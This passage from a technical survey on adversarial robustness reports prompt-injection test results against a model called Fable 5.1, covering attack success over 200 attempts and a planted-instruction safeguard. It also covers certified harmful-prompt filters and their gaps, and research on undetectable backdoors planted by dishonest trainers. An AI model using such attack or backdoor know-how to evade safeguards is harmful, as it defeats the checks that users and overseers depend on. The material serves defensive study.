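Gray Swan chose attack texts from public competitions, selecting ones that had worked against several models. Anthropic leaves models that competitors had attacked directly out of the table, because texts tailored to a model would make it look worse than the rest. The table therefore measures risk under fixed attacks, not under attacks designed for Fable 5.1.

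In a different test, an automated attacker was allowed 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained it on those scenarios against earlier Claude models. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but they broke only 31 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, all 40 would almost certainly have been broken. A stronger attacker succeeded on 56.87% of attempts and broke 38 scenarios. When Anthropic added a safeguard that checks incoming text for planted instructions, the stronger attacker's success rate fell to 12.80%, but it still broke 36 scenarios. The safeguard therefore looks much less effective over 200 attempts than it does on a single attempt.

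Anthropic considers this test far more permissive than real conditions, because attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and each attempt risks detection. This is a reasonable argument for also reporting success rates for fewer attempts, but it depends on how well the operator detects and stops repeated attempts, which these rates do not measure.

It is also unclear which model the figures describe. Fable 5.1 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a filter detects possible cybersecurity content. In the test with the weaker attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, including all the successful attacks. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself. In the theory's terms, the classifier h is the whole product, including its filters and fallback models.

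Results also depend heavily on the task. VentureBeat reported that for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, attacks in one coding environment failed on all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, though safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card.

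### Certificates and training guarantees for text

Certifying a text model requires first defining the perturbation set. In 2019 Robin Jia and colleagues certified film-review classifiers against attackers who may replace each word with one from a fixed list of similar words. They calculated bounds on each layer's outputs that hold for every combination of replacements, much like the bounds used in conservative certificates for images.

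In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues introduced a certificate for filters that detect harmful prompts. Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a request. The filter checks the full prompt and the 20 versions made by removing between 1 and 20 tokens from the end, and it raises an alarm if it judges any of the 21 harmful. One of these is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, no permitted addition can hide it, however many times the attacker tries.

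This protection makes false alarms on harmless prompts more likely. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of the texts it checks, 21 checks could flag up to 21% of harmless prompts. The certificate also doesn't cover rewordings or longer additions, and it gives no protection if the filter misses the original request. Kumar and colleagues extended the method to text inserted elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of versions to check then grows quickly.

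*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* proves a different kind of bound for small changes to the input. A deterministic rule's vulnerability is at most 1 minus the expected probability that its decision stays the same under such changes. Computing the bound still requires establishing that probability. For attacks that change more of the input, the thesis relies on a model fitted to experiments. According to the thesis, theory developed for images is hard to apply to language partly because text is discrete and models generate it one token at a time.

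A high-probability training guarantee exists in a formal sense. If a model has 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, and gives deterministic answers, there are at most 2^(128 billion) such models. This class is finite, so the union bound from the realizable case applies to robust ERM for any perturbation sets. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 1.8 trillion independent examples are enough.

Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the other conditions are just as hard to meet. Some setting of the weights must withstand every permitted rewording, the judge must be right about every answer, and the examples must come from the same distribution as the requests the model will receive. Training must also carry out robust ERM exactly, which adversarial training only approximates.

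## What the guarantee does not promise

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the model's expected robust loss is at most ε above the lowest in the class. This is a much weaker statement than "attacks on this model will rarely work".

### An average over inputs

Because the robust risk is an average over inputs, a value of 1% can mean that attacks always succeed on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. If each input describes a person, the same people may be exposed every time. A group that makes up 2% of the population could have a robust risk of 50% while the overall risk is only 1%.

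One remedy is to apply the theorem to each group separately. With ten groups and δ = 0.001 for each, all ten bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 99%. The learner then needs a full-sized sample from every group, including the rare ones.

The average also assumes that the attacker starts from a randomly drawn input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that this fits few real attackers. Spammers and malware authors write their inputs from scratch, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it any face or mask. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make an undetectable change to an input they hadn't chosen, and found no compelling example.

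An attacker who can choose among many inputs is much more likely to succeed. If the robust risk is 1% and an attacker can search through 1,000 independent inputs, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. An attacker may also succeed by submitting unaltered inputs and waiting for a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on unaltered inputs. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

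A bound on average robust loss limits the total damage when inputs are drawn at random. If the robust risk is at most 1%, then on average at most ten of 1,000 such inputs are vulnerable. That is useful for spam, where the harm adds up message by message, but not for a lock that an intruder has to open only once. By the union bound, a robust risk of one in 100,000 is enough to be 99% sure that none of 1,000 inputs is vulnerable. In the realizable setting, reaching that risk takes on the order of 1,000 times as many examples as reaching 1%. In the agnostic setting, it may be impossible with any amount of data.

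### A probability about the training method

Suppose 1,000 teams each train a classifier with δ = 0.01. On average, up to ten will get a classifier whose expected loss on attacked inputs exceeds the bound, and the theorem gives no way to tell which. If the teams collected separate samples, some can fail while others succeed. But teams that all ran the same deterministic method on the same public data set have the same classifier, so either all 1,000 meet the bound or none does.

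A customer who looks at the 1,000 classifiers and then picks one can't rely on the 99% either. Similarly, a confidence interval from a test set isn't reliable for a model chosen because it scored best of many on that test set.

Lowering δ takes relatively few extra examples, because Montasser's bounds and the earlier one for 1,000 hypotheses depend on it only through log(1/δ). In the earlier bound, lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the number of examples from 9,765 to 17,134, and all 1,000 teams then meet the bound together with probability at least 99.9%. At that point an unlucky draw is a much smaller concern than the chance that somebody collected the sample badly, which δ doesn't cover.

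### The best in the class may be bad

The bound compares the classifier with the best one in its class, so it permits a high risk when the best classifier's risk is high. The most robust CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier got about 26% of attacked test images wrong. If no network in the class has a lower robust risk than that, a learner with ε = 0.05 can meet the guarantee with a robust risk of about 31%.

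A richer class may contain a better predictor, but it has a higher VC dimension and needs more examples. It doesn't help when the attacker can make inputs with different labels identical, because no predictor can tell those inputs apart.

The learner can at least detect the problem. The classifier with the lowest robust risk will probably have a robust training error close to that risk, and the lowest robust training error in the class can't be higher than this classifier's. So if every classifier in the class fails on at least 30% of the attacked training examples, the best robust risk is unlikely to be much below 30%.

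### Changes outside the perturbation set

The guarantee covers only the alterations in U(x). Gilmer and colleagues tested alterations outside this set on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. By mid-2018 nobody had broken the network within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and changed only background pixels, at least a few pixels away from the strokes of the digit. A person could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which needed no knowledge of the network, drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. The median number of tries before an error was six.

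This was one network on a simple data set, and nobody had designed it to handle such changes. But real attackers do make them. For example, people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Even shifting the whole picture by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, is usually a large change when measured pixel by pixel.

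Enlarging U(x) to include several kinds of change requires no new theorem. The optimal worst-case sample size stays the same because it doesn't depend on U, but the lowest robust risk in the class can rise because a single classifier has to withstand every kind of change in U(x). In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved that, for a simple family of distributions, resistance to one kind of change conflicts with resistance to another. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their networks trained against several kinds at once were less robust than networks trained against each kind alone.

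An enlarged set of alterations still contains only those its designer thought of. The bound of Campi and colleagues also covers wider alterations than those used in training, but someone has to specify the wider region.

### When the test data come from somewhere else

The guarantee requires test inputs to come from the same distribution D as the training sample before the attacker changes them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that learned to spot abnormal lung scans before 2019. It may miss the signs of COVID-19 because no training scan showed them.

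The guarantee extends to two kinds of small shift in the data distribution, but these don't cover a new disease. If the new distribution is within total variation distance t of D, the robust risk rises by at most t, so a bound of 9% becomes 19% at t = 0.1. If the shift only moves each input within its own perturbation set and doesn't change its label, the ordinary risk on the new data is at most the old robust risk.

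No learner that must always answer can have a useful guarantee for arbitrary test inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues therefore let the learner abstain. It first trains a classifier h on n labeled examples. An attacker who knows the sample, h and the learner's program then replaces any number of n test inputs with anything. The learner sees the resulting batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to reject. The true labeling function f must belong to the class and not change. An answer is wrong if it differs from f on the submitted input, as under the error-region loss.

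Their algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Choose an h that fits the training sample.
2. Look for another function c in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2. Stop when no such c exists.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the search stops, h's errors on the accepted inputs make up at most a fraction ε of the batch, because otherwise f would qualify as c and the search would continue. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it rejects few unaltered test inputs, which come from the same distribution.

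With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker submits, the share of the batch that the learner accepts and gets wrong is at most

ε = √( (2d/n)·log₂(2n) ) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ),

and the share of the original test inputs that it would reject is at most the same number. With d = 10 and δ = 0.01, reaching ε = 0.05 takes about 145,500 labeled examples and equally many unlabeled test inputs.

This guarantee even covers an attacker who finds a single error and submits it repeatedly. The copies make up a large share of the batch, so some c exposes them. A method that classifies each input separately can't detect the repetition. To test this, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues built a batch of handwritten letters, half of which were near-copies of eight misclassified letters. A simplified version of their method, trained only to distinguish the batch from the training data, kept both errors and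 unnecessary rejections low. SelectiveNet, an existing abstaining network that does not use the batch, failed on the copies.

### What abstention costs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the training sample and the batch must each have on the order of d/ε² inputs. Robust learning with a known perturbation set needs only d/ε in the realizable setting. A service that has to answer immediately has no batch to inspect, but it can review each day's inputs afterwards.

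The guarantee also puts no useful limit on how many altered inputs the learner rejects. The rejected share of the batch is at most ε plus the share the attacker altered. An attacker who alters every input may therefore get them all rejected, which prevents errors but also stops the service.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the best function in the class is imperfect. When that function errs on a share η of both the training and test distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and rejection rate are both below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%.

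A system trained mostly on one group of people may also abstain more often on another. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues warn that developers might use abstention as an excuse not to collect representative data. They advise against using their method for tasks such as classifying gender from photographs of faces.

### Rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron relies on exact ERM on artificially labeled data, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) makes the task easier by letting the learner reject the entire test set. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have error at most ε on the test distribution. It must accept with high probability if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, but it may reject after a harmless shift.

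One method compares the averages, average squares and other low-degree moments of the test inputs with those of the training distribution, and rejects the whole test set if any differ noticeably. If the moments match, a low-degree polynomial that fits well on the training distribution also fits well on the test distribution, because its squared distance from another low-degree polynomial depends only on these moments. For linear classifiers on n normally distributed coordinates, a refined method takes time n^O(log(1/ε)). *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives a learner that rejects inputs one at a time and has a similar running time.

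These methods require no assumptions about the test inputs, but they do require a well-behaved training distribution. They also can't remove errors that every classifier in the class makes. Let λ be the lowest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in the class achieves. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that an error proportional to λ is unavoidable.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions on the distributions, an efficient method for rejecting whole test sets yields an efficient method for rejecting individual bad inputs, and vice versa, although the second task looks much harder. A learner that rejects a test set has detected some difference between it and the training data. The construction turns this into a weak rule for telling single test inputs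 from training inputs, and strengthens the rule by splitting the inputs into regions. It rejects the regions that contain almost only test inputs. In the other regions, either the original learner accepts or test inputs are rare.

The equivalence also suggests that an efficient learner of either kind will be hard to find for linear classifiers under arbitrary training distributions, because it would solve a long-standing open problem about learning logical formulas. Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the test set.

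Other work from 2026 keeps the assumptions about the training data and improves or extends the methods. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) fits a polynomial classifier, then filters out test inputs on which the classifier might not keep its accuracy. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to systems that imitate an expert's actions, letting them hand back control in unfamiliar surroundings.

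### When someone else does the training

Every sample-size theorem assumes that the trainer ran the training method it describes, and a customer who buys a model has to trust that this happened. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier that passes every efficient test an honestly trained one would pass. With a secret key, the trainer can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. For some simple types of network, this holds even if the customer inspects all the weights and the training data.

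Even if an honest method always returned classifiers with zero robust risk, the trainer could deliver one with a robust risk of 1, and no efficient test would distinguish the two. An efficient attacker without the key would find hardly any more errors on the dishonest classifier than on the honest one. No efficient program could certify the honest classifiers as robust either, because it would fail to certify the dishonest one and so distinguish them.

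Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the trainer who holds it. Their own result covers a class of networks with many layers, where even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in spotting the tampering. The trainer plants a different kind of flaw, which lets them find distinct inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. Finding comparable pairs without the key is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Robust risk for small alterations doesn't measure this kind of flaw.

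The customer could demand a proof that the trainer ran the agreed program with genuinely random choices. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that producing the proof takes much more work than the training itself, and that this approach suits a trainer who supplies only computing power. It is much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise.

Randomised smoothing offers only partial protection because its certificates don't guarantee correct answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a dishonest trainer can corrupt the answers throughout a neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that smoothing reliably returns the wrong answer there.

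One proposal is to remove planted flaws without looking for them. Suppose the true label is close to a linear function of the input. To label x, the procedure picks two random points on a line through x, chosen so that each on its own is distributed like an ordinary input. It queries the model at both points and extrapolates to x. A model that passed an accuracy check is right on nearly all ordinary inputs, so both answers are probably good, even if the trainer has tampered with the answer at x. Repeating this and taking the median makes a bad result very unlikely.

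The procedure needs no labeled examples, but in its basic form the extrapolation can multiply the model's small errors by about the number of coordinates. The procedure also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Similar methods work when the labels are close to a polynomial or to a function such as a shallow decision tree. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every distribution, so the customer has to know something about the true labels in advance.

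Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a weaker attacker in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger input, and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. If the defender has unlimited computing power, whether it can do so depends essentially on the VC dimension of the function class, much as learnability does. Any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. However, they show under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits.
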